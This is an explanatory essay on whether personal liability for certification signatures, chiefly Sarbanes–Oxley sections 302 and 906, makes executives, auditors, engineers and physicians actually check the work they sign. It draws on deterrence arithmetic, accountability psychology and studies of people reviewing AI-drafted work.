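# Personal certification signatures: does liability make the signer check the work?

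## What is a certification signature, and what is it meant to force?

A certification signature is a named person's signed statement that a piece of work is correct or was done properly, with consequences for the signer if the statement is false. Laws and professional rules require these signatures from company executives, audit partners, engineers, architects, physicians and lawyers. Other people have usually done much of the work, and the threat of liability is supposed to give the signer a reason to check it before it goes out. Whether it does matters more now that AI systems draft a growing share of what professionals sign.

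On 2 February 2026, Twist Bioscience, an American maker of synthetic DNA, filed its report for the last quarter of 2025. The chief financial officer, Adam Laponis, signed once for the company, as its "authorized officer", and twice in his own name, on certificates required by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The chief executive, Emily Leproust, signed a matching pair of certificates. The longer certificate states that the signer has reviewed the report and that, as far as the signer knows, it contains no material falsehood and the accounts give a fair picture of the company. American executives sign these certificates every quarter. In May 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, proposed to let companies report every six months instead, but the half-yearly form would also include officers' certifications, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *SEC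 Proposes to Ease Reporting Burden for Public Companies With Semiannual Reporting*.

A chief financial officer writes little of such a report alone. EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) reports that 92% of 102 companies surveyed collected sub-certifications, which are signed assurances from subordinates that the chief executive and chief financial officer rely on. A quarter of the companies collected them from 51 or more people for each report. Most of these people are senior, since only 9% of companies regularly ask managers to sign. The count therefore mostly leaves out the staff who compile the figures. Only 3% of companies ask sub-certifiers whether AI contributed to what they supplied.

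All four of the Twist Bioscience certificates named the wrong document, an annual report for the year to December 2025, when the company's financial year ends in September. PLI's *SOX Certifications*, a blog post for securities lawyers, reports that SEC staff wrote on 19 February to ask for a full amendment, and that the company filed one. The SEC often writes to companies about such errors. They are a little odd, because the SEC prescribes the text of the certificate word for word and leaves little to fill in besides the names, the form and the period.

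The mistake is good evidence that neither officer checked the wording of the certificates carefully, but poor evidence of how well they checked the report, on which both may have spent days. An error-free certificate doesn't show how closely the signer examined the accounts either. Apple's *Certifications of Chief Executive Officer and Chief Financial Officer* (2026), in which Tim Cook names the right form and quarter, is one example.

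### Identifying, authorising and certifying

A signature can identify a person, authorise an action, or certify that something is true. Lawyers who write about signatures in general have mostly focused on identity and consent. In slides on the basic functions of handwritten signatures, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, lists identifying a person, tying that person to the content of a document, and showing an intention, such as to be bound by a contract. Its model law on electronic commerce similarly requires a method of signing that identifies the person and indicates their approval of the information. Approving information is a weaker commitment than certifying that it is true. For example, a tenant who signs a lease approves its terms but doesn't promise that the landlord described the boiler correctly.

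The legal treatise *The Signature in Law* also has a heading for a "cautionary function", the old idea in contract law that having to sign makes people stop and think before they commit themselves. This is closer to the purpose of a certification signature, but a certifying officer has to think about whether other people's work is right, rather than about their own interests as a tenant does.

Unlike an authorisation, a certificate can be false, and the signer can be held responsible if it is. Only a certificate therefore gives the signer a stake in whether the work is correct. An authorisation can be unwise or beyond the signer's powers, but a manager who approves an invoice has said "pay this", and has said nothing untrue if the invoice later proves to be padded.

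It also explains why officers cannot delegate the certification. An agent can commit another person to a contract, but an agent's reading a report does not mean that the other person has read it. Laponis could sign the report on the company's behalf, because a company can act only through people with authority to act for it, but nobody else could have signed Laponis's certificates. When the SEC wrote the certification rule, in *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), it barred officers from having someone else sign under a power of attorney, citing the importance of the certification. The ban still stands in eCFR's *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports* (2026).

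In practice, one signature often does all of this. An engineer's seal on a drawing shows whose drawing it is, releases it to the builder and vouches for the design. This causes problems when a signer means only "go ahead" but the people who later rely on the signature think it means "I checked".

### From signature to scrutiny

The signature is meant to force scrutiny, meaning an examination that could find an error in time to change or stop the work. Reading alone may not qualify, because an officer without access to the records behind a polished report could not find most of the errors that matter, and reading it after release is too late to stop them.

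A rubber stamp is a signature given without scrutiny, whether or not the work is sound. The term applies to an executive who signs an unread report in which every figure is right, but not to one who examined the report properly and missed a well-hidden fraud.

FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, which gives lawyers' advice for executives, says certifying officers should have read and understood the whole filing and be able to give a basis for believing each statement in it. It advises them to ask what supports each statement, who verified it, what the risks of error are and whether anything is missing. This is advice to cautious clients, and a court might accept less, but it is a fair description of scrutiny.

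A signature leads to that kind of behaviour only if several conditions are met. The signer must be a named person, not a department. Carter Ledyard's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) explains that the Sarbanes–Oxley certification provisions cover chief executives and chief financial officers, but not the employees who sub-certify to them. The signer also needs a stated duty, as in "I have reviewed this report", because a bare signature doesn't specify what the signer could have failed to do.

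Errors must then have some chance of being discovered. The mistake at Twist Bioscience was visible in a public document, and the SEC sent its letter 17 days later. An invented sale is not visible in the document, so it is discovered only if someone investigates, an insider talks, or the company runs out of money. One way to investigate is a back-check, a later and independent re-examination of a sample of signed work.

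The most obvious function of a signature is to let anyone who finds an error trace it to the signer. Carter Ledyard notes that certifying makes it hard for the two officers to disclaim knowledge of what their company disclosed. Sub-certification works against this. The Act was meant to make the two officers ultimately responsible, and according to FindLaw, sub-certificates risk shifting that responsibility to someone else or leaving no one sure who holds it.

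Personal liability means that the signer, and not only the employer, can face punishment, damages, or loss of licence or office. For instance, a false certificate could help the SEC show that an officer is unfit and get a court to bar that officer from running a public company. The signer may face no penalty for lesser errors. In the Twist Bioscience case, the remedy PLI reports was a corrected filing by the company.

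Finally, the signer has to foresee all this and check more as a result. The SEC hoped signers would do so. It wrote in 2002 that investors had lost confidence partly because they believed that officers might not be paying enough attention to their companies' reports. Legislators can put a name, a duty and a penalty into a statute, and they can pay for inspectors, but the extra checking is the one step they cannot enact, so that is the step that needs evidence.

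### What someone must prove against the signer

Sanctions differ in how much an accuser has to prove, and lawyers distinguish four liability standards. Suppose a regional manager makes up $10 million in sales, so the company reports $50 million instead of the true $40 million, and the chief financial officer certifies the report.

- Under a knowledge standard, the officer is liable only for having known that the sales were invented and signed anyway.
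- Recklessness is enough to catch an officer whose accountants had warned that the sales looked fake, and who signed without asking further.
- Negligence reaches an officer who had no warning, but who failed to compare the sales with the cash received, as a competent officer would have done.
- With strict liability, the officer made every check that a competent person would make, the forgeries got past all of them, and the officer is liable all the same because the figure was false.

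An officer who knew of the fraud is liable under any of these standards, and each standard on the list also covers signers who would not be liable under the one before it. One signature can fall under several standards at once, since a criminal prosecutor, a regulator and a shareholder may each have to prove something different.

The SEC said its 2002 rule gave officers a new legal duty to sign but did not change the standard of legal liability. Officers who signed their companies' filings could already be liable for false statements in them.

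The wording of the certificate is separate from the liability standard, though the two are easy to confuse. In the Sarbanes–Oxley certificate, the officer vouches for the report's accuracy only "based on my knowledge", but claims without qualification to have reviewed it. An officer who signs without reading the report may be honest about knowing of no errors, but has still made a false statement about the review, even if the report is correct.

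### What would count as evidence

The most convincing evidence of scrutiny comes from watching the signer. The four direct measures are the time the signer spent on the work, the changes they made to it, the errors they caught, and their refusals to sign.

None of them is perfect. A signer can spend hours turning pages without thinking about them, but one who spent two minutes on a 100-page report cannot have examined much of it, so time is better evidence of a rubber stamp than of scrutiny. The SEC estimated that "reading and thinking critically about each quarterly and annual report" would take five hours per company, and it assigned a quarter of this to outside professionals. That leaves three and three-quarter hours per report for the company's own people, including the two officers who have to certify. The estimate came from law firms and other advisers who help companies with their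 filings, not from timing actual reviews, so it is a modest forecast of the scrutiny each report would get.

Changes to a document are informative if they affect its substance. One company told EY that its sub-certifications seldom turn up formal concerns but do prompt conversations and suggested edits to the draft, which a count of formal objections would miss. Errors caught are better evidence, though a count of five means little without some idea of whether there were six errors to catch or sixty. Refusals to sign are the clearest evidence, because they stop the work. But they may be rare for a good reason, if staff correct a document as soon as they learn that the signer is unhappy with it.

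Most of this checking happens in private, and companies have little reason to publish it. Researchers therefore use indirect measures, mainly the quality of the finished work and how markets react. If signers check more, fewer companies should have to correct their accounts later, and investors should trust the figures more.

Market reactions are also limited as evidence of whether officers check what they certify. A rise in share price when an officer certifies reflects what investors believe about the officer's checking, and the price would rise just as much if they mistook a rubber stamp for scrutiny. The SEC listed investor confidence among the benefits it expected from certification. That confidence may well be worth having, but it is a separate benefit from scrutiny.

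Both indirect measures are most misleading when a signature rule is introduced alongside other reforms. Sarbanes–Oxley is the clearest example. The release that introduced the officers' certificates also required companies to maintain "disclosure controls and procedures", meaning systems that get the right information to the people who decide what to publish, and to evaluate them regularly. Less than a year later, the SEC implemented another section of the Act in *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003), which required management to report annually on the company's internal controls.

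Better controls can reduce errors even if the chief financial officer never reads the report. Suppose that serious errors fell from ten in every hundred reports to six. Signers might have begun to check, but the fall could also have come from new control systems while signers went on as before, or from managers who became more cautious after the recent accounting scandals. Corrections may also rise just after a reform while new reports are getting better, because stronger controls uncover old mistakes.

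To isolate the effect of the signature, researchers would usually compare companies that had to sign with similar companies that took on the new controls without the new signatures. The SEC's rule left no obvious comparison group because it applied to large and small companies, to banks, and to foreign companies that file annual reports in the United States. Researchers therefore have to look for accidental differences in timing or coverage, or for a profession that introduced a duty to sign without other changes.

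### Who signs

Signers vary widely in how closely they are involved in the work. Chief executives and chief financial officers certify reports that cover whole companies, though they never see most of the transactions. In some countries the partner who led an audit signs the report by name, while elsewhere only the firm's name appears. Engineers seal drawings and calculations, as do architects under similar rules. NSPE, the American society of professional engineers, holds that an engineer must be in responsible charge of the work, so reviewing finished drawings is not enough. Supervising physicians countersign notes and reports that trainees and other clinicians wrote. Lawyers sign what they file in court, and in American federal courts that signature certifies a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law, whether a junior colleague or an AI system produced the draft.

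## Why would personal liability make a signer check, and when would it not?

Lawmakers who impose personal liability want the signer to weigh the time that checking takes now against the penalty that may come later. A simple model of deterrence puts the comparison in one line. A signer who cares only about their own costs will check the work if

p × c × q × S > k

- p is the chance that the work contains an error.
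- c is the share of errors that checking catches.
- q is the chance that someone later finds a missed error and traces it to the signer.
- S is the sanction, in dollars.
- k is the cost of checking, in dollars.

The left-hand side is the average penalty that the signer avoids by checking.

Suppose that 5% of the documents reaching a signer contain a serious error. Checking catches 80% of these errors and takes $75 worth of the signer's time, and the sanction for a missed error that is traced to the signer is $50,000. If only 2% of missed errors are ever traced, checking saves the signer an average of 5% × 80% × 2% × $50,000, or $40 per document. This is less than the $75 it costs, so the signer doesn't check. If 10% are traced, checking saves $200 and the signer does check. The signer breaks even when 3.75% are traced.

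In this arithmetic, making the sanction five times as large has the same effect as making the signer five times as likely to get caught. But signers can't pay more than they own. Raising a fine from $50,000 to $250,000 makes little difference to someone with $40,000 in savings, so a legislature that raises the fine without paying for inspectors may get less checking than it hoped.

Suppose the drafts improve and only 0.5% contain an error. Even with a 10% chance of tracing, a $75 check now saves the signer only $20 on average, so the signer stops checking. Skipping the check makes sense if an error would cost other people $10,000, because checking would prevent only $40 of harm on average. But if the error could bring down a footbridge and cost $5 million, checking would prevent $20,000 of harm on average, and the signer would still skip it. The signer would start checking again only if the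 sanction rose to $187,500 or the chance of tracing rose to 37.5%.

Better drafts can lead to more errors getting out. If 5% of drafts contain errors and the signer checks them, 1% of documents go out with errors. If only 1.8% of drafts contain errors, checking saves just $72, so the signer stops checking and 1.8% of documents go out with errors.

### Beliefs, effort and stakes

A signer decides how much to check based on the error rate they believe in, which may be far from the true one. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, gives an example in which a worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are spends about 12 minutes less on each task than a worker who knows the true rate. Counting the extra defects, the over-trusting worker ends up 33.5 minutes worse off. On the same assumptions, a worker who thinks errors are ten times more common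 than they are is only about 7 minutes worse off.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a fuller model of the same decision. Their worker can do a task or hand it to an AI system, and can then put any amount of effort into verifying the result. With slightly simplified symbols, the worker's net gain from verifying is

(1 − a) × [(b + l) × w − r] × φ(s) − v(s)

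Here a is the chance that the AI system got the task right, so 1 − a corresponds to p. The detection rate φ(s), which corresponds to c, rises with effort s at a diminishing rate. The cost of effort, v(s), corresponds to k. The term in square brackets is the worker's stake in an error. The worker gains b from success and loses l from failure, but a worker who finds an error must redo the task at a cost r and gets it right only with probability w.

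Having to redo faulty work makes checking less worthwhile for the signer. In the example above, if each error found costs the signer $1,000 to sort out, the gain from checking falls from $200 to $160. Huang and colleagues also show that a small difference in skill can change behaviour abruptly. A worker who is slightly worse at spotting errors than a colleague may find that verifying is never worthwhile and pass everything through, while the colleague verifies carefully, and both are acting rationally. Liability is one way to close the gap between the worker's and the employer's stakes in the outcome. In the paper's illustration, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer.

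Experiments on AI assistance partly support this account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised trial in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from AI when a correction took extra effort (r in the fuller model). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI programming tools, cites research in which people engaged more in checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them.

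People may also check more carefully when they have something at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Nine studies found it and four did not. Many of the nine used online crowdworkers who gained nothing by being careful, while all four that didn't find it used experts on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that the lack of incentive explains much of the bias. It may explain some, but experts also know more, so they catch more errors in the same time, and the studies can't separate the effect of expertise from that of motivation.

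Many professionals would check even without the threat of liability, out of pride or conscience. The inequality describes only what liability adds for people who otherwise wouldn't check.

### What else a signer can do about liability

Checking is only one way for a signer to reduce the risk, and other ways are often cheaper. If an error has a 10% chance of being traced to the signer, each unchecked document costs the signer $250 in expected penalties. A checked document costs $125, with $75 for the check and $50 in expected penalties for the errors it misses.

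A signer can refuse the job, and should if the fee is less than $125. But a signer who refuses a whole category of work hasn't checked any of it. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* reports something similar. Almost all the clinicians interviewed said that the lack of clear law on AI liability made them less willing to rely on AI recommendations. One psychiatrist said it made each such decision feel "like standing on sand". A doctor who ignores an AI recommendation for that reason hasn't found anything wrong with it.

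The signer can also charge more. A $300 fee makes even unchecked signing profitable, but the signer receives it whether or not they check, so the comparison between $200 and $75 doesn't change. Higher fees keep careful people willing to sign, but they increase checking only if the client pays for the checking itself, for instance by the hour, which lowers k.

Insurance weakens the incentive to check. If an insurer covers 90% of the $50,000, the signer stands to lose only $5,000, and checking saves them $20. In this example, the signer has no financial reason to check once insurance covers more than 62.5% of the loss. An employer's promise to indemnify the signer has the same effect. Insurers can restore some of the incentive by raising premiums after a claim, or by refusing to pay unless the signer can show that they checked. Insurance can't spare the signer a prison sentence or restore a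 lost licence, so those sanctions remain a reason to check even when the signer is insured against damages.

Some signers collect sub-certifications, which are assurances from subordinates. These lower the error rate the signer expects and provide someone to blame if things go wrong. If the subordinates really checked, the lower expectation is justified. If they didn't, the signer is falsely reassured and has even less reason to check the work.

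A signer can build a defensive file of notes, checklists and emails to show that they behaved reasonably. This takes time and may not catch any errors, but someone who has to write down a reason may notice that they don't have one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, endorses the advice that doctors should record why they accepted or rejected an algorithm's recommendation, and that "the system said so" isn't a good enough reason. It also reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI use may have been a factor.

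The records a signer keeps as a legal defence depend on what the signer expects a court to blame. A doctor who follows a wrong AI recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, and one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring it. The two risks may not be equal. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable if they had rejected the AI's advice. If real juries behave the same way, the legally safest record is one that shows agreement with the AI, and liability discourages doctors from rejecting advice they have checked and suspect is wrong.

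### When not knowing is safer

A standard that punishes only knowing violations can discourage signers from checking. In the earlier example of the regional manager's invented sales, a chief financial officer who never looks can't be convicted of knowingly certifying a false report. An officer who looks and finds nothing is equally safe, but one who finds the invented sales must either confront the manager and delay the report, or sign and become guilty.

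With the earlier numbers, checking costs $75 and finds an error in 4% of cases, each of which costs $1,000 to sort out. An officer who checks therefore spends $115 on average and avoids no penalty, because honest ignorance carries none. Raising the sanction for knowing falsehood to $5 million doesn't help, because it gives officers a stronger reason to avoid finding errors as well as a stronger reason not to sign what they know to be false.

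Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts may treat people who strongly suspected a fact and deliberately avoided confirming it as if they had known it. This covers an officer who tells the accountant "don't put that in writing", but not one who is merely busy and incurious, or who has let staff learn over the years that bad news is unwelcome. A recklessness standard has a similar weakness, because punishing officers who ignore warnings gives them a reason to avoid receiving any.

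Under a negligence standard, signers gain nothing by staying ignorant, because failing to check is itself the fault. In the worked example, negligence and strict liability create the same incentive to check. A negligent signer pays $200 per document for the errors that a competent check would have caught. Under strict liability, the signer's expected penalty is $250 without a check and $50 with one, so checking also saves $200. Careful signers still pay that $50 for errors they couldn't reasonably have found. This affects who is willing to sign and at what price, and it may encourage a few to look harder than custom requires. A negligence standard spares them the $50 but requires someone to decide what a competent check would have been.

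The certificate also states that the signer has reviewed the report, which can make signers more likely to check because they always know whether that statement is true. But it deters them from signing without reading only if someone can prove that they didn't read the report, and a signer who just flipped through it can still claim to have reviewed it.

### When several people sign

Adding a second signer can weaken each signer's reason to check. Suppose Ana and Ben both sign a document, each can catch 80% of the errors, and each faces the full $50,000 liability, with a 10% chance that a missed error is traced. If Ana believes Ben has checked, she expects an error in 1% of documents instead of 5%, and checking again would reduce her expected liability by only $40, so she skips it. Ben reasons the same way about Ana, and neither checks the document.

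Splitting the sanction further weakens the incentive to check. If five signers share the $50,000 equally, each stands to lose $10,000. Checking then saves each of them $40, even if they know that nobody else has checked.

An older experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, suggests that relying on one another is a problem in practice. In it, 144 students worked on a simulated flight task, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. An automated aid told them when to press buttons, but it failed to mention six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and maps were always right, so a glance at them would have exposed every mistake.

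The students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events on average, and followed 3.25 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than people working alone. Neither telling the students that they *must* verify the aid's instructions nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made a significant difference. Only an explanation of the two typical mistakes helped. Students who received it followed 2.59 wrong instructions, against 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

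The co-pilots in this experiment also had a stack of multiplication problems to work through, which may have made them less useful as checkers. This limits what the experiment can show about an attentive partner, but it matters less for a second signer, who usually has other work to do. None of the students faced a penalty, so the experiment doesn't rule out that liability would have changed their behaviour.

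### Signing as a reminder to be honest

A signature could also work without a threat, by reminding people to be honest. In 2012, the psychologist Lisa Shu and four colleagues published a paper claiming that people lie less on a form if they sign a declaration of honesty before filling it in, at the top, than if they sign at the bottom. In one of its laboratory studies, 101 participants received a dollar for every puzzle they said they had solved. The paper reported that 79% of those who signed at the bottom exaggerated their score, against 37% of those who signed at the top. It also reported that, in a field study of 13,488 car insurance customers, those who signed at the top said they had driven about 10% further than those who signed at the bottom. Governments tried the idea on their own forms.

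Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, tried to replicate this result in six studies with 5,794 participants and found no effect. One was a direct repeat of the puzzle study with 1,235 people. All five researchers behind the original paper helped write up the failure. The team also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had odometer readings about 15,000 miles apart before the experiment began, which random assignment should have prevented.

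In August 2021, Data Colada, a blog about research methods, published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, not merely bungled the randomisation. The recorded distances were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles, with none above that, so about as many customers had supposedly driven 40,000 miles as 10,000. Customers also tend to round their mileage, and these had done so in their earlier reports, but the new figures showed no rounding. The journal's retraction notice is dated 13 September 2021, according to Many Co-Authors, a site where researchers document the origins of their data. Two years later, *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, 2023) reported that someone had tampered with the data from the puzzle study too. A hidden record in the spreadsheet indicated that several rows had originally been in different experimental groups.

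This episode leaves no good evidence that moving the signature box makes people more honest. It is weaker evidence against certification signatures, because participants were reporting on themselves. They already knew the truth and only had to decide whether to tell it, while a certifying officer has to find it out. Most of the later studies also did not penalize lying. Kristal and colleagues stressed that they had tested where people sign, and drew no conclusion about whether signing is better than not signing.

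### When accountability makes people think

Psychologists use "accountability" more broadly than lawyers use "liability", to mean expecting to have to justify oneself to somebody, with or without a penalty. In the standard review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in 1999 that accountability produces careful, self-critical thought only under certain conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to answer for it. They must not know what their audience wants to hear, and must believe it is well informed and interested in accuracy. City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, a post about accountability in public office, gives the same conditions from Tetlock's work. Lerner and Tetlock added that the audience should have a legitimate reason to ask, and should care how people reached their judgement as well as what it was.

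Under other conditions, accountability can make thinking worse. People who know what view their audience wants tend to adopt it, which saves effort. If they have already committed themselves, they look for ways to defend what they did. Hall (2015), reviewing later work, also notes that accountability can either strengthen or weaken biases.

Signers meet some of these conditions. They know about their liability well before they read the document, and any regulator or plaintiff's lawyer who questions them will be well informed. But that questioning would come much later, if at all. The people waiting for the signature want it within days, and the signer knows this. A chief executive who has already promised investors a good quarter will also find it hard to read the accounts with an open mind.

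The last of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions reflects a distinction between process and outcome accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, describes managers choosing whether to judge people by their efforts or their results. A certificate can make its signer accountable for both, since it can include a claim about process ("I have reviewed this report") and a claim about outcome ("it contains no material falsehood").

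Outcome accountability punishes careful signers who are unlucky and leaves careless ones alone when their work happens to be fine. If errors are rare, it provides very little information about an individual signer for years. Process accountability can start with the first document, but it rewards whatever the overseer can see, and a completed checklist is much easier to see than thought. In a National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers write that accountability, depending on its form, may change how analysts think or only what they say they think.

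### Accountability and automated aids

Since the 1990s, researchers have tested how accountability affects people who use automated aids, with mixed results. In Skitka's study of people working alone, those with an aid missed an average of 2.44 of six unannounced events, while those without one missed 0.18 of the same six. People who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more mistakes. This fits the idea that responsibility matters, but people who had done badly may have been more inclined to say that the aid was in charge.

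*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. In the best-known test, published in 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made some students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and those students made fewer automation errors. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify enemies in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but accountability removed the difference.

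Professionals responded less. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline-type scenarios flown by trained pilots, and found that making them accountable had no significant effect.

Pilots who said afterwards that they felt accountable for their performance made fewer errors. This may be because feeling accountable made them fly more carefully, or just because careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

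The closest recent test of what a signature is meant to do is Liu and Wu's (2026) *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They asked 96 licensed physicians to diagnose ten written cases. The physicians gave a first diagnosis, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and could change their diagnosis if the advice differed. They were randomly assigned to four groups of 24, which differed only in what the system displayed about responsibility.

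| What the system told physicians | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility (control group) | 59.2% |
| The physician bears full responsibility | 59.6% |
| Physician and AI share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made almost no difference. With so few physicians, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of nine percentage points to a gain of ten, so it doesn't prove responsibility is useless. The physicians were also only told on a screen that they were responsible. Nobody could sue them over an invented patient, so q and S were both zero, and the inequality predicts no extra checking from a self-interested physician.

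The reminders given when the physician and the AI disagreed look much more promising, though it isn't clear that they worked by increasing scrutiny. Physicians in that group changed their diagnoses more often than those in the control group. If GPT-5.2 was usually right when the two disagreed, they could have improved just by deferring to it. But the group with shared responsibility also changed its diagnoses more often than the control group and did no better, so deference alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The study could not detect checking in cases where the physician and the AI agreed, which may be where it matters most, because physicians then went straight on to the next case, even if both were wrong.

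Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, measured scrutiny more directly by planting errors. University students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis and received eight suggestions from an AI system, four of them deliberately flawed. One of the flawed suggestions cited references that didn't exist. The main comparison covered 129 students. Some only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to write down why. Writing a reason cut acceptance of the flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%. Acceptance of the sound ones didn't fall, so the students had become better at telling the two apart rather than just rejecting more suggestions overall.

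This is a good result for process accountability, and it required no sanction. But the students still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions, and many of their reasons were superficial. Some lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong, so their c in the inequality was low, and a threat can't raise it much at the time of the check.

Pressure can also lead people to reject work they should accept. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants who had reason to worry about how they looked to others followed an AI system's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, even though they knew the system was right 85% of the time. The answers they chose instead were right only about 25% of the time, so they did worse. Treating changes to the AI's work as evidence of scrutiny would therefore have been misleading.

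Responsibility also seems to depend on having a real choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions to choose from, though they could always reject them all. People with one option felt less responsible for a crash than people with two or more, and they decided faster. Having six options made people feel no more responsible than having two. Participants rejected all the options in fewer than 2% of decisions, perhaps because doing nothing wouldn't have saved the drone. A signer who can't realistically send the work back is in much the same position as the participants with one option, and a larger penalty would not give that signer more choice.

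## What do Sarbanes–Oxley certifications require, and how often are they enforced?

A month before Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the SEC tried out certification on the country's largest companies. Its *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements*, dated 27 June 2002, applied to companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion. Their chief executives and chief financial officers could either swear that their latest reports were materially true and complete or explain under oath why they couldn't. The SEC (2002) first named 945 companies, and the list soon grew to 947.

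Officers of 691 companies had to respond by 14 August. According to CNN/Money's *SEC's not-so-sweet 16* (2002), the SEC found that 16 companies had failed to vouch adequately for their accounts. Many of these, including Enron and WorldCom, already had well-known accounting problems. A handful of companies, such as the lender Household International, restated their results because of the exercise. This is some evidence of scrutiny, since someone evidently rechecked the figures.

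The order did little to stop officers who were willing to lie. *Assessing the Deterrent Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Certification Provisions* (Lacey, George and Stoltenberg, 2005) notes that the list also included HealthSouth, a hospital chain in the middle of an enormous fraud.

### What officers certify under section 302

President George W. Bush signed the Act on 30 July 2002. Section 302 gave the SEC 30 days to make certification a permanent part of quarterly and annual reports, which it did mainly through Rule 13a-14. Under the U.S. Code, the chief executive and chief financial officer each certify that:

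- They have reviewed the report.
- As far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing that would make it misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.
- As far as they know, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition and results.
- They are responsible for the company's controls, have designed them so that material information reaches the top officers, have evaluated them within the 90 days before the report, and have published their conclusions.
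- They have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls.
- They have indicated in the report whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation.

The SEC interpreted "fairly presents" as requiring more than compliance with accounting rules. For example, a retailer that made its whole profit by selling a warehouse could follow every rule and still give readers the wrong idea of how its shops were doing. Its officers would have to make sure the report as a whole didn't mislead.

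The SEC also widened the clause about controls. The "disclosure controls and procedures" in its rule cover everything a company must report, not only its accounts, so they should alert the officers to a serious lawsuit or the loss of a major customer.

The certificate therefore vouches for both a particular document (item certification) and the system that produces and checks documents (process certification). Process certification is more realistic for a chief executive whose company records millions of transactions. But an officer can run good controls without reading the report closely, so the officer's statement that they reviewed it still matters.

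### Why the certificate covers controls

On their own, the two statements about accuracy would reward officers for staying ignorant. The clauses about controls make ignorance harder to defend.

The chief financial officer may have had no idea that the regional manager invented $10 million in sales, but has still certified that the company has controls to bring such facts to light and that the officer recently evaluated them. An investigator can ask to see the evaluation. If there wasn't one, the officer has signed a false statement, even without knowing about the invented sales. An officer who does find out about the fraud must tell the auditors and the audit committee, or make another false statement in the next certificate.

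This doesn't fully remove the excuse of ignorance. An officer can design sensible controls, evaluate them honestly and still be fooled by a good forgery. Courts also have to decide whether an officer's ignorance shows recklessness. *SOX 302 Certifications*, Zito's 2007 review of the case law, describes a lawsuit in which investors in WatchGuard argued that Congress had meant to end the "head-in-the-sand" defence. The judge accepted that certification made it somewhat more reasonable to infer deliberate recklessness from an officer's ignorance, but dismissed the case because the investors needed stronger evidence of the officers' state of mind.

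The SEC let companies decide how to evaluate their disclosure controls, but recommended that they set up a committee to determine which information was material and when they had to disclose it. These disclosure committees report to senior management, including the two officers who sign the certifications.

Companies also built chains of sub-certification, which the Act doesn't require. In a typical chain, a plant manager signs for the plant's figures, a divisional controller relies on that signature to sign for the division, and the chief financial officer relies on the controller's. Zito credits the idea to lawyers, accountants and consultants, and reports that the forms became longer and more complex every year.

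A chain of sub-certificates gives the company a record that its controls exist. But Zito doubts that the CEO and CFO could escape liability just by pointing to their subordinates' assurances. As of 2007, Zito had found no SEC case based on a false sub-certificate.

Sub-certification also depends on the signers' honesty. At Tenet Healthcare, a hospital company, gross revenue rose 118% while costs rose only 16.5%. The SEC alleged that senior executives had exploited a loophole in Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and concealed how much the company's growth depended on it. These executives had signed sub-certificates. Tenet paid a $10 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations.

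### The criminal certificate under section 906

Section 906 requires a second, much shorter certificate. In it, the officers certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and fairly presents the company's condition and results (FindLaw, *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*). They don't have to say they reviewed the report or evaluated any controls.

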